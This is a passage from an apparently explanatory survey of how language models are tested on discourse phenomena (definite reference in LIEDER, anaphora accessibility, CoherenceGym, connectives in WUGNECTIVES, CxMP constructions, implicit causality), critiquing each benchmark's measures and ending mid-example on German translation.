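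## How can a failure be traced to one rule of reference?

A model that continues "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat" with "The cat follows him" has made a mistake, but this does not show which rule it lacks. The model may not have learned that "the cat" needs a cat that the text has introduced. It may have learned this but misread the negation, or it may just favour the last noun it read. Zhu and Frank built LIEDER to separate such causes. They kept Schuster and Linzen's two-clause contexts but put the same noun in both clauses, so that the contexts differ in how many dogs they introduce. They also added a plural continuation.

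### Four conditions on "a dog" and "the dog"

Zhu and Frank take four conditions from research on meaning. Existence requires a definite noun phrase to refer to something the text has introduced, so "The dog barks at night" is odd after "John doesn't own a dog". Uniqueness requires that the text has introduced only one such thing if the phrase is singular, so the same sentence is odd after "John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too", because the reader can't tell which dog is meant. Plurality requires a phrase like "the dogs" to refer to more than one thing.

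The novelty condition requires each indefinite noun phrase to introduce a new entity, so "John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too" is about two dogs, not one dog with two owners. A model without this condition would miscount the dogs and then apply the other three conditions to the wrong number.

Each context in LIEDER has two clauses, and either of them may contain a negation. This gives four contexts, which Zhu and Frank combine with a singular and a plural continuation:

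| Short name | Context | "The dog is very cute" | "The dogs are very cute" |
|---|---|---|---|
| John only | John owns a dog but Mark doesn't own a dog. | fits | odd |
| Mark only | John doesn't own a dog but Mark owns a dog. | fits | odd |
| Both | John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too. | odd | fits |
| Neither | John doesn't own a dog and Mark doesn't own a dog either. | odd | odd |

Three of the eight combinations are felicitous and five are not. A continuation should have a higher probability in any felicitous combination than in any infelicitous one, which gives 3 × 5 = 15 comparisons. Zhu and Frank wrote 16 items with different nouns and verbs, each in all eight combinations, for a total of 128 texts. Accuracy on a comparison is the share of the 16 items in which the felicitous continuation has the higher total log probability.

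Most of these comparisons are not strict minimal pairs. Seven keep the continuation and change the context, three keep the context and change the continuation, and five change both. Changing the context introduces the problem of the stock continuation. Zhu and Frank's main results do not control for it, but re-scoring with "It's not a big deal" gave the same pattern.

That control cannot help when only the continuation changes. The control sentence has a single probability within one context, so dividing by it doesn't change whether "The dog" or "The dogs" is more probable. Suppose a model assigns "The dogs are very cute" 4 bits more surprisal than "The dog is very cute" after any context. It will prefer the singular after one dog, which is correct, and after two dogs, which is wrong, and neither result will be evidence of how it handles reference.

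### The comparison that models failed

Zhu and Frank tested seven models: three sizes of Llama 2, two of Llama 3, and OpenAI's babbage-002 and davinci-002. They also asked 80 people to rate the continuations on a scale from 1 to 7. They scored people by comparing average ratings, just as they compared probabilities for the models.

All the models were at or near ceiling on existence, giving "The dog is very cute" a higher probability when one of the two men owned a dog than when neither did. They were also close to perfect on plurality, giving "The dogs are very cute" the highest probability when each man owned a dog. People showed the same pattern.

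The models did worse on the comparisons between one dog and two. "The dog is very cute" should be more probable after the John-only context than after the context in which both men own a dog, but only one of the seven models, Llama 3 70B, did better than chance on this. People were right on 75% of the items. Larger models were not generally better, as accuracy on one of these comparisons fell with each increase in the size of Llama 2.

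A score of 75% on 16 items is 12 correct, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 90%. For a model with 8 correct, the interval is 28% to 72%. The intervals overlap, so the gap between people and the models on this comparison is suggestive at most. People's score may also be too low, because the two ratings in each comparison came from different people.

### Is novelty the missing rule?

Zhu and Frank saw two possible explanations for the weak comparison. The models may lack uniqueness and accept "the dog" whenever there is at least one dog. Or they may lack novelty and fail to notice that if two men each have "a dog", there are two dogs. Zhu and Frank rejected the first explanation because the models nearly always preferred "The dog" to "The dogs" after a context with one dog, and concluded by elimination that the models lack novelty.

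This step does not hold. "The dogs" is wrong after a context with one dog because of plurality, and Zhu and Frank's own list of the 15 comparisons files these cases under plurality. A model that had never learned uniqueness would prefer "The dog" there too. Other results in the study do bear on the choice. The table shows what to expect from a model that lacks one rule and is otherwise perfect:

| Comparison | Model without uniqueness | Model without novelty | The seven models |
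|---|---|---|---|
| "The dog" after John only, against both | chance | chance | chance, except Llama 3 70B |
| "The dog" against "The dogs" after one dog | passes | passes | near ceiling |
| "The dogs" after both, against one dog | passes | chance | near ceiling |
| "The dog" after one dog, against "two dogs" | chance | passes | better than with "a dog" twice |

The last row comes from an additional experiment with contexts like "John owns two dogs and Mark doesn't own a dog". These contexts state the number of dogs explicitly, so a model can detect the violation of uniqueness without relying on novelty. All the models disfavoured "The dog" more clearly after such contexts than after "John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too", which is evidence that they have at least some sensitivity to uniqueness.

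The third row is a problem for the conclusion about novelty. If a model treated the two mentions of "a dog" as the same animal, it should not find "The dogs" more likely after that context than after a context with one owner. The models made this distinction almost perfectly, so something in them responds to the second dog. The results fit a difference of degree better than a missing rule, because the second dog affects the models enough to make "The dogs" likely but not enough to make "The dog" unlikely.

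Both rows can also be explained without counting. "John owns two dogs" contains the word "dogs", so a model that tends to repeat words would give more probability to "The dogs" and less to "The dog". Likewise, "and Mark owns a dog too" puts the two men in parallel, and texts of that form may often continue with a plural subject.

Zhu and Frank tested their conclusion by changing the context in which both men own a dog to "John owns a dog and Mark owns a different dog". The word "different" should help if the models had trouble inferring that there were two dogs, but not if they lacked the uniqueness rule. Accuracy rose significantly, and it also rose when Zhu and Frank included contexts with "doubt" and "failed" in place of the negation.

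This is the best evidence for a difficulty with novelty, but "different" does more than make the count clearer. Only the infelicitous context contains the word, so anything about it that makes "The dog is very cute" less likely will look like an improvement. For example, it invites a comparison between the two dogs, which might make the next sentence more likely to begin with "John's dog" or "They". To test whether the effect is specific to the dog, one could compare how much "different" lowers the probability of the singular continuation with how much it lowers that of "It's not a big deal".

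### The nearer dog

The two contexts in the comparison that the models failed also differ in how recently they mention a dog. In the John-only context, the dog appears in the first clause, and a clause about Mark separates it from "The dog is very cute". In the context where both men own a dog, the second clause also mentions one, right before the continuation. A model that prefers to refer to recently mentioned things will tend to favor the infelicitous text.

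The Mark-only context shows the effect of this. It introduces one dog as well, but in the second clause. All seven models gave "The dog is very cute" a higher probability after Mark only than after John only on more than half of the items, although both are felicitous. All of them also scored higher when the one-dog context in the comparison with two dogs was Mark only. Here is how such a preference could hide a rule, with invented numbers in which a second dog adds 2 bits and a dog in the earlier clause adds 3:

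| Context | Surprisal of "The dog is very cute" |
|---|---|
| Mark only | 20 bits |
| John only | 20 + 3 = 23 bits |
| Both | 20 + 2 = 22 bits |

This model penalises the second dog every time. It passes when the Mark-only condition (20 bits) is compared with the both condition (22 bits), but fails when the John-only condition (23 bits) is compared with the same condition. A researcher who looked only at the second result would wrongly conclude that the model cannot distinguish one dog from two.

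Zhu and Frank call this the distance effect. In their introduction they present a strong sensitivity to distance as something that sets models apart from people, but on a majority of the items people also rated the continuation higher after Mark only. They accept in their discussion that the effect may reflect how people use language and need not be a defect. People were better than models at noticing the second dog in spite of it.

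The same effect may explain part of the low systematicity of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Zhu and Frank re-analyzed Schuster and Linzen's data and found that the models were more accurate when the clause that introduces the entity came second, next to the continuation. The effect was significant for the items with negation (p = 0.016) and for all four contrasts together (p < 0.001).

Take the contexts in which Mary finds a shirt but no hat, and suppose that a model's preference for the noun that exists is worth 2 bits and its preference for the noun it read last is worth 3. The table gives the advantage of "The shirt is blue" over "The hat is blue" for this model and for one that has only the preference for the last noun:

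| Context | Model with both preferences | Model that favours the last noun |
|---|---|---|
| Mary found a shirt but she didn't find a hat. | 2 − 3 = −1 bit | −3 bits |
| Mary didn't find a hat but she found a shirt. | 2 + 3 = +5 bits | +3 bits |
| Average | +2 bits | 0 bits |

Both models get one context right and one wrong, so both score 50% by item and 0% on systematicity. Only the average over the two orders shows that one model is sensitive to which thing exists. The re-analysis shows that order matters in the real data, but not how much of the models' failure it explains. Estimating that would require the sizes of the preferences as well as the number of correct choices.

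Distance may also be the wrong explanation for the results on these sentences. Whenever the dog is in the earlier clause, the later clause is negative, so the models could be reacting to the negation at the end of the context. *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* varies distance without changing negation, using 16 short texts from a 1987 reading study. The antecedent came an average of either 5.6 or 15.2 sentences before the expression that refers back to it, and surprisal tended to rise with distance in all five models, as people's reading times do.

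A second experiment kept the number of intervening sentences at about 15 and varied the distance in time and space within the story. A mechanic kicks a metal chair and then drives home for a tool, which takes either ten minutes or two hours, and the text later mentions "the metal furniture". In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, surprisal was lowest when the events were close in time and space and highest when they were far apart in both, a difference that the number of intervening sentences can't explain.

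A third experiment added a rival antecedent, such as a wooden desk that the mechanic walks past. Rivals that are typical pieces of furniture make it harder for people to find the right antecedent, but none of the five models showed the expected pattern. This resembles the LIEDER results, in which the place of a dog in the text had a clear effect and the presence of a second dog a weak one. The study has too few texts for significance tests, so the resemblance is only suggestive. The suggested explanation is that an architecture biased towards recent text will produce distance effects by itself, but has nothing built in that makes similar entities compete.

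### Entities that last for one sentence

LIEDER tests whether a model tracks how many entities a text has introduced. Zhu and colleagues test whether it tracks how long an entity remains available for a pronoun, a property linguists call anaphora accessibility. They rely on dynamic semantics, a family of theories that treat the meaning of a sentence as a change to a running record of the discourse. "A farmer worked in the field" adds a farmer to the record permanently, while "Every farmer worked in the field" provides a farmer for "he" only until the end of the sentence.

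The study covers "every", conditionals, negation and disjunction (sentences with "or"). For each experiment, the team prepared 32 sentence frames with different characters and events, using GPT-4o to suggest words and linguists to check the results. They tested six models, four from the Llama 3 family and two from OpenAI. They also recruited 104 people to choose the more acceptable of two texts, and 85 of them passed the attention checks.

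Because the contrasts differ in which words the two texts share, the study uses three measures:

| Contrast | What stays the same | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| "a" and "every"; "and", "if" and "whenever" | the pronoun's clause, which can stand inside the sentence or after it | difference of differences |
| "owned", "didn't own" and the double negation | the continuation | probability of the continuation given the context |
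| "either ... or", "or" and "and" | neither context nor continuation as a whole | SLOR, which corrects for length and word frequency |

For "every", Zhu and colleagues considered a direct comparison of the two contexts too lenient and used the comparison of one-sentence and two-sentence versions instead. The invented surprisals below show why. One model has the rule, and the other merely finds "he" unlikely anywhere after "every":

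| Model | Text | Pronoun in the same sentence | Pronoun in the next sentence | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the rule | A farmer | 30 bits | 32 bits | 2 bits |
| Has the rule | Every farmer | 33 bits | 38 bits | 5 bits |
| Finds "he" unlikely | A farmer | 30 bits | 32 bits | 2 bits |
| Finds "he" unlikely | Every farmer | 33 bits | 35 bits | 2 bits |

Both models pass the direct comparison, since 38 and 35 bits are more than 32. Only the model with the rule has a larger increase in surprisal after "every". The published formula subtracts probabilities. However, an influence that multiplies both probabilities by the same factor cancels only if one subtracts surprisals (negative log probabilities) instead.

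The Llama models were right on 75% to 86% of the items with "every", the two OpenAI models on about 66%, and people on 94%. Zhu and colleagues applied the same measure to conditionals such as "If the farmer owns a cow, he beats it. It is a big one". The "it" in the first sentence is fine, but the second sentence is odd because there may be no cow. The models were right on 95% to 100% of the items with "if" and 92% to 100% of those with "whenever", while people chose as the theory predicts in 80% and 65% of cases. With continuations that begin with "he", people even preferred the conditional.

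Zhu and colleagues interpret the models' scores as knowledge of where the entity stops being available, but the scores could also reflect style. In the sample item without a conditional, the one-sentence version is "The farmer owns a cow, and he beats it and also feeds it". This sentence joins two clauses with "and" and then adds a third verb, so splitting it in two may make it more natural. The conditional version has only one "and". If splitting improves the plain text for reasons of style, a model will pass the item whether or not it has learned where the cow stops being available.

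GPT-4o's probabilities were not available, so the team asked it to pick the more acceptable text. It chose as the theory predicts on 86% of the items with "every", matching the best Llama model, but on only 57% of those with "if" and 23% of those with "whenever". This result may come from the model or from the method of asking, and the team can't tell which because it did not ask the other six models the same question.

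### What "In fact" changed

Negation has no version in which the pronoun would be fine inside the same sentence. "The farmer didn't own a cow and it was away on the meadow" is as odd as the version with two sentences, so a comparison of sentence boundaries has no baseline. Zhu and colleagues therefore compared the summed surprisal of the same continuation after the affirmative, negative and doubly negative contexts about the farmer's cow, with and without "In fact" at its start. The table gives the percentage of items with the expected preference:

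| Comparison | Six models, average | Lowest and highest | GPT-4o, when asked | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Owned" over "didn't own" | 69.6 | 63.5 and 76.0 | 76.0 | 81.8 |
| The same with "In fact" | 26.6 | 13.5 and 33.3 | 77.1 | 72.9 |
| Double over single negation | 60.4 | 38.5 and 78.1 | 78.1 | 59.4 |
| The same with "In fact" | 74.5 | 47.9 and 91.7 | 81.2 | 62.9 |

Adding "in fact" doesn't change whether there is a cow, and it shifted people's choices by less than ten points. All six models did better on the double negation with the phrase than without it, which suggests that they had struggled partly because the construction is clumsy. On the simple comparison, adding the phrase lowered their average by 43 points, a reversal that Zhu and colleagues attribute to reliance on particular words.

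The phrase could cause the reversal by itself, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose "In fact" has a surprisal of 12 bits after "The farmer owned a cow" and 6 bits after the denial, and the remaining words have 30 bits after the first context and 33 after the second. The total is then 42 bits for the felicitous text and 39 for the infelicitous one, so the model fails, although the words about the cow are still less surprising where there is a cow. People asked which text is more acceptable can disregard how predictable "In fact" was, and apparently GPT-4o could too.

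The low scores on the double negation may also have a simpler cause, an extra word in the continuation. In the sample items, the continuation is "It was just away on the meadow" after the double negation and "It was away on the meadow" in the other contexts. The word "just" adds its own surprisal to the sum, which counts against the double negation. It is unclear how much this contributed to the failure of the two models with 8 billion parameters.

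### "Either" and the expected "or"

Disjunction reverses the usual effect of negation. "Either there was no treasure, or it was guarded by the dragon" is felicitous although its first half denies that there was a treasure. The second half describes what holds if the first is false, and in that case there was a treasure for "it" to refer to. For the same reason, "Either there was a treasure, or it was guarded by the dragon" is odd. Leaving out "either" should make no difference to reference, but replacing "or" with "and" should make the text odd, since both halves would then have to be true. The table gives the percentage of items with the expected preference:

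| Felicitous text | Infelicitous text | Six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either there was no treasure, or ... | There was no treasure, and ... | 100 | 95.9 |
| Either there was no treasure, or ... | Either there was a treasure, or ... | 98 to 100 | 83.5 |
| There was no treasure, or ... | There was no treasure, and ... | 48 to 76 | 90.6 |
| There was no treasure, or ... | Either there was a treasure, or ... | 8 to 58 | 52.9 |

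The models were almost perfect whenever the felicitous text contained "either". Without it they were unreliable, and in the last row five of the six preferred the infelicitous text. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models' success depends on this word.

The measure contributes to this result because SLOR scores the whole sentence, including how expected the word "or" is. After "Either there was a treasure", a model can give "or" a probability close to 1, while after "There was no treasure" the word is much less predictable. "Either" is fairly surprising at the start of a sentence, but SLOR subtracts the surprisal that a word has from its frequency alone, which removes much of that penalty. An infelicitous text with "either" can therefore score better than a felicitous one without it, even if the pronoun has a lower surprisal in the felicitous text.

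The comparison in the second row avoids this problem because both texts contain "either" and differ only in "no" and "a". It is the closest to a minimal pair in the experiment, and the models did better on it than people did. For the other rows, one could leave out the surprisal of "or" and score only "it was guarded by the dragon", which is the same in all four texts.

The word "either" affects people's judgments too. They preferred "Either there was no treasure, or ..." to the version with "a treasure" in 83.5% of cases, but in only 52.9%, close to chance, when the felicitous text lacked "either". Zhu and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that "either" may make the intended reading easier to find.

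## Can the same method test coherence, connectives and the choice of pronouns?

A text is coherent if its sentences belong together. In "The lone ranger rode off into the sunset. Then he jumped on his horse", both sentences are well formed and "he" has a referent, but the events come in the wrong order. Beyer and colleagues use this example to introduce CoherenceGym, a set of tests from 2021 that applies the SyntaxGym procedure to whole texts.

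In tests of reference, a theory predicts which text is odd, because nobody can describe the collar of a dog that doesn't exist. Tests of coherence lack such a clear prediction. A writer could repair the ranger's story by reversing the events, by replacing "then" with "earlier", or by adding that he had stopped for the night, so no single word is the error. The researcher therefore has to choose an edit that makes a coherent text incoherent. The edited text may still make sense, or it may be worse for some other reason, such as bad grammar, so a low score can result from a poor edit instead of a weakness in the model.

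Each CoherenceGym suite makes one kind of edit to texts from an existing corpus. The score is the share of items in which the model finds the altered version more surprising, measured by mean surprisal because the versions can differ in length. The models were the smallest GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a larger relative that its makers trained further on Reddit conversations. Chance is 0.50:

| Edit | Items | GPT-2 | DialoGPT |
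|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle a whole story | 1,871 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Shuffle all but the last sentence of a story, score the last | 1,871 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Shuffle a whole dialogue | 967 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Shuffle all but the last turn of a dialogue, score the last | 967 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Replace a story's ending | 1,871 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Replace the person a clause is about, score the rest of the clause | 273 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
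| Replace a pronoun with a repeated noun, news articles | 512 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| The same, fiction | 98 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Let one speaker contradict themselves | 4,041 | not tested | 0.59 |

Beyer and colleagues collected no human judgments for these suites, although they planned to. Human scores are therefore unknown, and 1.00 may be the wrong standard for some of the suites.

### Shuffled stories

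Researchers have long tested coherence by shuffling a text's sentences. In one test story, the narrator's friends always invite the narrator to go dancing. The narrator finally goes along, dances terribly and breaks a friend's toe. The story ends with "The next weekend, I was asked to please stay home." GPT-2 assigned higher surprisal to the shuffled version of such stories 86% of the time. When only the sentences before the ending were shuffled and only the ending's surprisal was compared, GPT-2 performed at chance.

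The whole-story score combines evidence from every sentence boundary, and some of that evidence has little to do with the plot. For example, "They think it's a lot of fun" is a poor opening because "they" has no antecedent, and a model can detect this without following any events. The other test uses evidence from only one sentence. Its context contains the same four sentences in both versions, so the topic doesn't help distinguish them.

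In this second test, the edit also fails more often to make the ending incoherent. In the published example, the shuffled context still mentions the broken toe, followed by the sentences about the friends who love dancing, so a reader can still work out why the narrator had to stay home. Beyer and colleagues found other endings that followed well from the sentence that shuffling put before them. Four sentences have 23 new orders, and five of these leave the fourth sentence in place. If the orders were random, about 22% of the endings would follow the same sentence as in the original. The score of 0.50 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-2 can't follow a story. DialoGPT's 0.44 is harder to attribute to noise, since 1,871 items give a 95% interval of about 0.42 to 0.46. Something in the shuffled contexts made the endings easier for DialoGPT to predict, and Beyer and colleagues don't identify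 what.

### Endings and repeated nouns

The edited story endings really are worse, because the corpus supplies an implausible ending for every story. In this story's implausible ending, the friends keep inviting the narrator for being so much fun. The scores of 0.61 and 0.57 equalled or beat those of the models in the paper that introduced the corpus. But the two endings share few words, so one of them may be more probable after any story. Scoring each ending without its story, and subtracting that from its score with the story, would show how much the story contributes.

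The suite in which a clause is about the wrong person has better controls. It uses Winograd schemas, sentences in which only knowledge of the world settles what a pronoun refers to. In one schema, the city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the test replaces "they" with either "the city councilmen" or "the demonstrators". Only "feared violence" counts towards the score, and these words are the same in both versions. GPT-2 scored 0.59, with an interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.53 when the whole sentence counted. The earlier study that Beyer and colleagues were replicating also found the words after the change more informative than the whole sentence.

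The test that replaces pronouns with repeated nouns has the weakest edit. In one item, the context mentions a man at the top of a ladder, and the edit changes "you can't see him yet" to "you can't see the man at the top of the ladder yet". The edited sentence is clumsy but coherent. Theories of reference predict a pronoun for something the reader already has in mind, so the repetition is only a poorer choice of words.

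Mean surprisal also favours the altered version, because the repeated phrase adds easily predicted words that lower the average. A model can therefore fail the item even if it gives the pronoun version the higher probability. We would expect such a test to produce scores near or below 0.50, so these scores are weak evidence of whether the models had learned when to use pronouns.

### Swapped connectives

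A connective such as "because" or "however" marks how two pieces of text are related. For this suite, Beyer and colleagues took passages from the proceedings of the European Parliament in which annotators had labelled the sense of each connective, replaced the connective with each of six others, and measured the surprisal of the text after it. Here are some of GPT-2's scores:

| Original | Replacement | Score | Does the replacement fit? |
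|---|---|---|---|
| "as", a preposition | "since" | 0.98 | no, it usually breaks the grammar |
| "since", time | "although" | 0.96 | no |
| "as", cause | "however" | 0.80 | no |
| "while", concession | "although" | 0.46 | yes |
| "though", concession | "although" | 0.43 | yes |
| "as", cause | "since" | 0.28 | yes |

The lowest scores come from replacements that mean much the same as the original. Beyer and colleagues predicted that such replacements would be less surprising than ones with a different sense, so the results partly confirm their hypothesis. But the score counts these items as failures, so an average over all six replacements understates the model's ability. GPT-2's six scores average 0.78 for causal "since" and 0.61 for causal "as". The paper reports 0.66 and 0.52, the result of dividing the sum of the six scores by seven.

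When "though" and "although" were swapped, GPT-2 also showed a fixed preference for "although". It found the text less surprising after "although" than after "though" in 84% of cases where the original had "although", and in 57% of cases where the original had "though". The 27-point difference measures GPT-2's sensitivity to the passage separately from its preference for one word, which neither figure does alone.

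High scores also need careful interpretation. One original reads "We were also outraged, however, at the tolerance of the left", and the altered version replaces "however" with "since". The result is ungrammatical, so a model can reject it without considering how the two statements are related. Some rows also contain very few examples. Every score for "as" in its concessive sense is 0.33, 0.67 or 1.00, which suggests that it was tested on only three passages.

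### One speaker or two

The contradiction suite keeps the wording the same and changes only the speaker. After a statement by someone who is a nurse, "i am a kindergarten teacher" appears either as the same speaker's next sentence or, following a marker for a change of speaker, as someone else's. A model that tracks who said what should assign the sentence a lower probability when it comes from the same speaker. DialoGPT did so in 59% of the 4,041 items. The test doesn't apply to GPT-2, which doesn't distinguish between speakers.

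With so many items, 0.59 is clearly above chance, but the edit often fails to produce a contradiction. Although the pairs came from a set that people had checked, Beyer and colleagues found cases like a speaker who mentions using nursing skills as a volunteer and then says they teach kindergarten, which one person can do. The result could also have an explanation that doesn't involve contradiction. People who meet online tell each other their jobs in turn, so "i am a kindergarten teacher" is a natural reply from a second person whatever the first one does. The same source has pairs labelled as neutral, and testing these would show how much of the effect comes from the change of speaker alone.

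### What connectives reveal about a wug

To choose between "because" and "although", a reader usually needs to know something about the things the text describes. Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025), in *WUGNECTIVES*, reversed this task by testing what a model infers from the connective about things it could not already know, which they gave invented names such as "wugs" and "daxes". They combined each of 740 statements with 12 phrasings of a question, which gave 8,880 items. The model passes an item if it gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so the test compares two answers to a question rather than two texts.

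Four versions of one statement show why the design is informative. The question is whether wugs are leafy vegetables, and the last column gives the answers of a model that pays no attention to the connective:

| Statement | Right answer | Ignoring the connective |
|---|---|---|
| Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | yes | yes |
| Because I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | no | no |
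| Although I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | no | yes |
| Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | yes | no |

A model that reasons from the words "hate" and "prefer" alone would score 100% with "because" and 0% with "although", so a high score on causal connectives means little by itself. Brubaker and colleagues tested 17 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On causal connectives, 13 of them scored at least five points above chance. On concessive connectives like "although", all 17 scored at chance, and often below it when the connective began the sentence. Relying only on "hate" and "prefer" would push scores below chance, but the chance-level results indicate that none of the models did so consistently.

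Items about time have a similar weakness. In "Wugfest happened before Daxday took place", the event mentioned first is also the earlier one. Always choosing the first-mentioned event scores 92.5% on connectives that, like "before", put the earlier event first, but only 56.4% on connectives like "after". Success with "before" is therefore poor evidence that a model understands the connective unless it also succeeds with "after".

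Model size made no clear difference, nor did instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A model trained to write out its reasoning before answering did best. It reached 82% on connectives that introduce an example, such as "for instance", but stayed at chance on those that mark concession. The models are small by current standards, so the results do not show how frontier systems handle concession.

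Brubaker and colleagues also replaced the invented words with real ones, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale". Scores rose, and larger models now did better. But a model can answer that mangos are fruits without reading the statement, so this version mostly measures knowledge of the world. Scores for concession still improved least. A model that relied only on its knowledge of mangos would do as well with "although" as with "because", so the concessive statements must have led some models towards the wrong answer.

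The right answers depend on an assumption that a reader could dispute. If someone loves tall buildings but prefers Austin to New York, Austin may still have tall buildings, just fewer of them. Brubaker and colleagues chose properties that they consider all-or-nothing, such as being an island, and acknowledge that this is debatable. They report no human answers, so it is unclear how many people would agree that the wugs in the third statement can't be leafy.

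### What a construction implies

*CxMP* returns to comparing two texts, and here the researcher knows where the error is. Each item has a sentence with a particular construction, followed by one that states part of its meaning correctly or incorrectly. After "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma", the right continuation is that helping Emma is more difficult than helping Lisa, and the wrong one swaps the names. The benchmark has about 43,000 pairs for nine constructions. It tests whether the second sentence follows from the first, which is narrower than testing whether a text is coherent.

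This time, three native speakers judged each of 896 items, and the majority chose the intended continuation in 96.65%. The exception was the conative construction, as in "She kicked at the ball", which leaves open whether the foot touched the ball. The majority chose the intended answer on only 67.86% of those items, and all three judges agreed on 44.64%, so a model's errors on this construction are weak evidence against it.

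Swapping the names in a test sentence can show that a model favours one name whatever its role. After "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", a model may correctly prefer Gianna as the one who provided it, but some models still prefer Gianna when the names are swapped. This bias was small early in training, when the models were close to guessing, then grew, and shrank again towards the end. A researcher who tested only one order of the names might mistake the bias in the middle of training for understanding.

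Small models trained on as much text as a child might hear were near chance on *CxMP*, and even open models with 70 billion parameters did poorly on some constructions. Two OLMo 2 models, whose developers published versions from many stages of training, scored about 80% on BLiMP after some 50 billion tokens and hardly improved after that, but their *CxMP* scores kept rising until the end of training. When invented words replaced the content words, a 70-billion-parameter model's scores fell sharply but stayed slightly above chance, so most of its success depended on familiar words.

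GPT-5 got most constructions right, but its probabilities weren't available, so it had to choose between the two texts in answer to a prompt. A version of GPT-5 also wrote the items, and a language model then filtered out pairs that it judged not to match. A model is likely to do well on items that it wrote itself.

### Who comes next?

Some contexts make one continuation more likely without making the others wrong. After "John aggravated Mary", people tend to continue with John, since they expect to hear what he did. After "John praised Mary", they tend to continue with Mary, who presumably did something to deserve it. Linguists call this implicit causality, and they call the tendency to mention a particular person next the next-mention bias. Testing it doesn't require an incoherent version of the text. The model's probabilities should shift in the same direction as people's choices.

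Upadhye, Bergen and Kehler (2020), in *Predicting Reference*, measured this by comparing the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. The two people always differ in gender, so the pronoun shows which of them it refers to. Each verb appeared in 24 sentence frames with different names and descriptions, half of them with the man first, so that a general preference for "he" would cancel out. The table gives the share of the probability that GPT-2 assigned to the subject of the sentence:

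| Text before the pronoun | Verbs like "aggravate" | Verbs like "praise" |
|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| "because" | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| "and as a result" | 0.31 | 0.47 |

After a full stop, the difference between the verbs was in the wrong direction. Transformer-XL, the other model, gave 0.51 in both cases. In an earlier study that Upadhye and colleagues cite, people mentioned the subject of verbs like "aggravate" in 60% of continuations after a full stop and 85% after "because". Upadhye and colleagues concluded that there was no compelling evidence that the models were sensitive to the verb, and only preliminary evidence that GPT-2 was sensitive to the connective.

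The second row suggests that this is too severe. After "because", GPT-2 gave the subject 21 points more with "aggravate" than with "praise", and Transformer-XL 16 points more. Both differences are in the expected direction and well outside the published margins of error. Upadhye and colleagues had tested the verbs against each other only after a full stop and looked at "because" only as a way to strengthen each verb's bias. People give an explanation after a full stop only about 60% of the time. A model that seldom predicts an explanation there will show little of the bias, even if it has learned which person the cause lies with.

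They also compared GPT-2 with people in other contexts. People continue with the subject 84.4% of the time after verbs of motion ("The man jogged to the woman") but only 51.0% after verbs of giving ("The man handed a gift to the woman"), where the recipient becomes important. GPT-2's figures were 63% and 54%. Replacing "handed" with "was handing" raises the human figure from 57% to 80%, and it raised GPT-2's from 54% to 62%. GPT-2 shifts in the same direction as people, but much less. The human figures come from different studies that used different sentences, so only large differences are meaningful.

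Later results are mixed and depend on the model. Davis and van Schijndel (2020), in *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models*, found that implicit causality affected which person models predicted, but not how they analysed sentence structure. In people it affects both. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) reports that the chat models ChatGPT and Vicuna both completed sentences with a pronoun for the object more often after verbs like "fear" than after verbs like "scare". But Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Causality-biases in humans and LLMs*, tested ten German and multilingual models without instruction tuning and found that only the largest purely German one distinguished the two kinds of verb after "because".

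To find out whether size or instruction tuning explained this disagreement, Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues, in *Instruction tuning modulates discourse biases in language models*, compared four German-capable models before and after tuning. The models wrote out whole continuations, 6,080 each, after German "because" or "and so". In people, a verb that strongly favours the subject after one connective favours the object after the other, which gives a correlation of −0.94 across verbs:

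| Model | Correlation before tuning | Correlation after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.07 | −0.16 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.09 | −0.72 |
| Llama, 8 billion | −0.08 | −0.74 |
| Mistral, 12 billion | −0.73 | −0.92 |

Size and tuning both matter, though tuning did not help the smallest model. The team also replaced the connective with a comma and counted how often the continuation gave an explanation. People gave one 81% of the time, and the untuned models 15 to 17%. Three of the four tuned models gave one between 41% and 93% of the time, while the smallest stayed at 12%. This supports the suspicion that earlier models mostly failed to predict an explanation. Part of the change may come from the prompt, because only the tuned models were instructed to continue the sentence.

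### When the pronoun doesn't show who it means

Comparing the probabilities of "he" and "she" works only if the two people differ in gender. After "John infuriated Bill.", the probability of "He" covers continuations about either man. In *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025) therefore had to ask the models directly. They tested whether models share a human asymmetry. People write about John more often when they have to continue from "He" than when they can start the sentence freely, because writers tend to use pronouns for subjects.

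The four models, including GPT-4o, received 541 items per task and four kinds of prompt. In most models, asking for a yes or no on whether the subject came next gave the most human-like results. Asking them to continue the sentence, as people do in the original experiments, gave the least human-like results. The best case was Llama with 70 billion parameters, where the choice of verb changed the answers by 19.4 points with a free start and 9.2 points after "He", compared with 47.2 and 28.8 points for people.

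### How translation fixes the meaning

A test of translation can get around this problem without asking any questions, because some languages mark differences that English leaves out. The German word for "cup" can be "Tasse", which is feminine, or "Becher", which is masculine, and a German pronoun has to match the noun. Take the English text "I like this cup. It comes from Vienna" and two possible translations:

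- Ich mag diese Tasse. Sie kommt aus Wien.
- Ich mag diese Tasse. Er kommt aus Wien.

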